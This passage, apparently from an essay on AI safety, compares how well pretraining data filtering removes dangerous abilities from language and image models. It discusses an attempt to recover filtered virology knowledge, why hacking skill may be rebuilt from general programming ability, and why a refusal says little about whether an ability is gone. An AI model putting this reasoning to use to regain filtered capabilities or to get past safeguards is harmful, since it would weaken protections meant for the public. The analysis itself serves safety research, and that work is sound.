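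A shortage of relevant text can't be the only reason the biology filter held up, because O'Brien and colleagues used a large collection of it in their own attack. The language model probably also had more to learn than an image model does when it picks up a new subject. A cartoon character looks much the same in every picture, whereas virology consists of thousands of separate facts, and learning one doesn't teach the others. That would also help explain why filtering works on a field of science but not on a general tendency such as toxicity. Image models learn new subjects quickly, so filtered-out nudity would probably come back more like toxicity than like virology.

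Filtering therefore looks most useful against abilities that need a lot of specific, hard-to-find knowledge. Hacking is a poor fit because the details of a flaw are often public once developers fix it, which makes practice material easier to find than text on weapons. The Kimi scores also suggest that a model with general programming skill can work out much of what a filter removes. Similarly, an image model that has learned about children and glasses separately can combine them. Removing examples of the forbidden thing will probably have a limited effect if the model still learns the knowledge and skills needed to produce it, and for hacking the effect may shrink as models get better at programming.

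Refusals are harder to compare because the first Stable Diffusion could not decline a request. It always drew something, so people who erased a concept from it had to make it draw something else instead. A language model can refuse, which is more useful to an honest user, who then knows that the model didn't just misunderstand the prompt. But a refusal is no better evidence that the model has lost an ability than an edited image model drawing an empty field when asked for a church.
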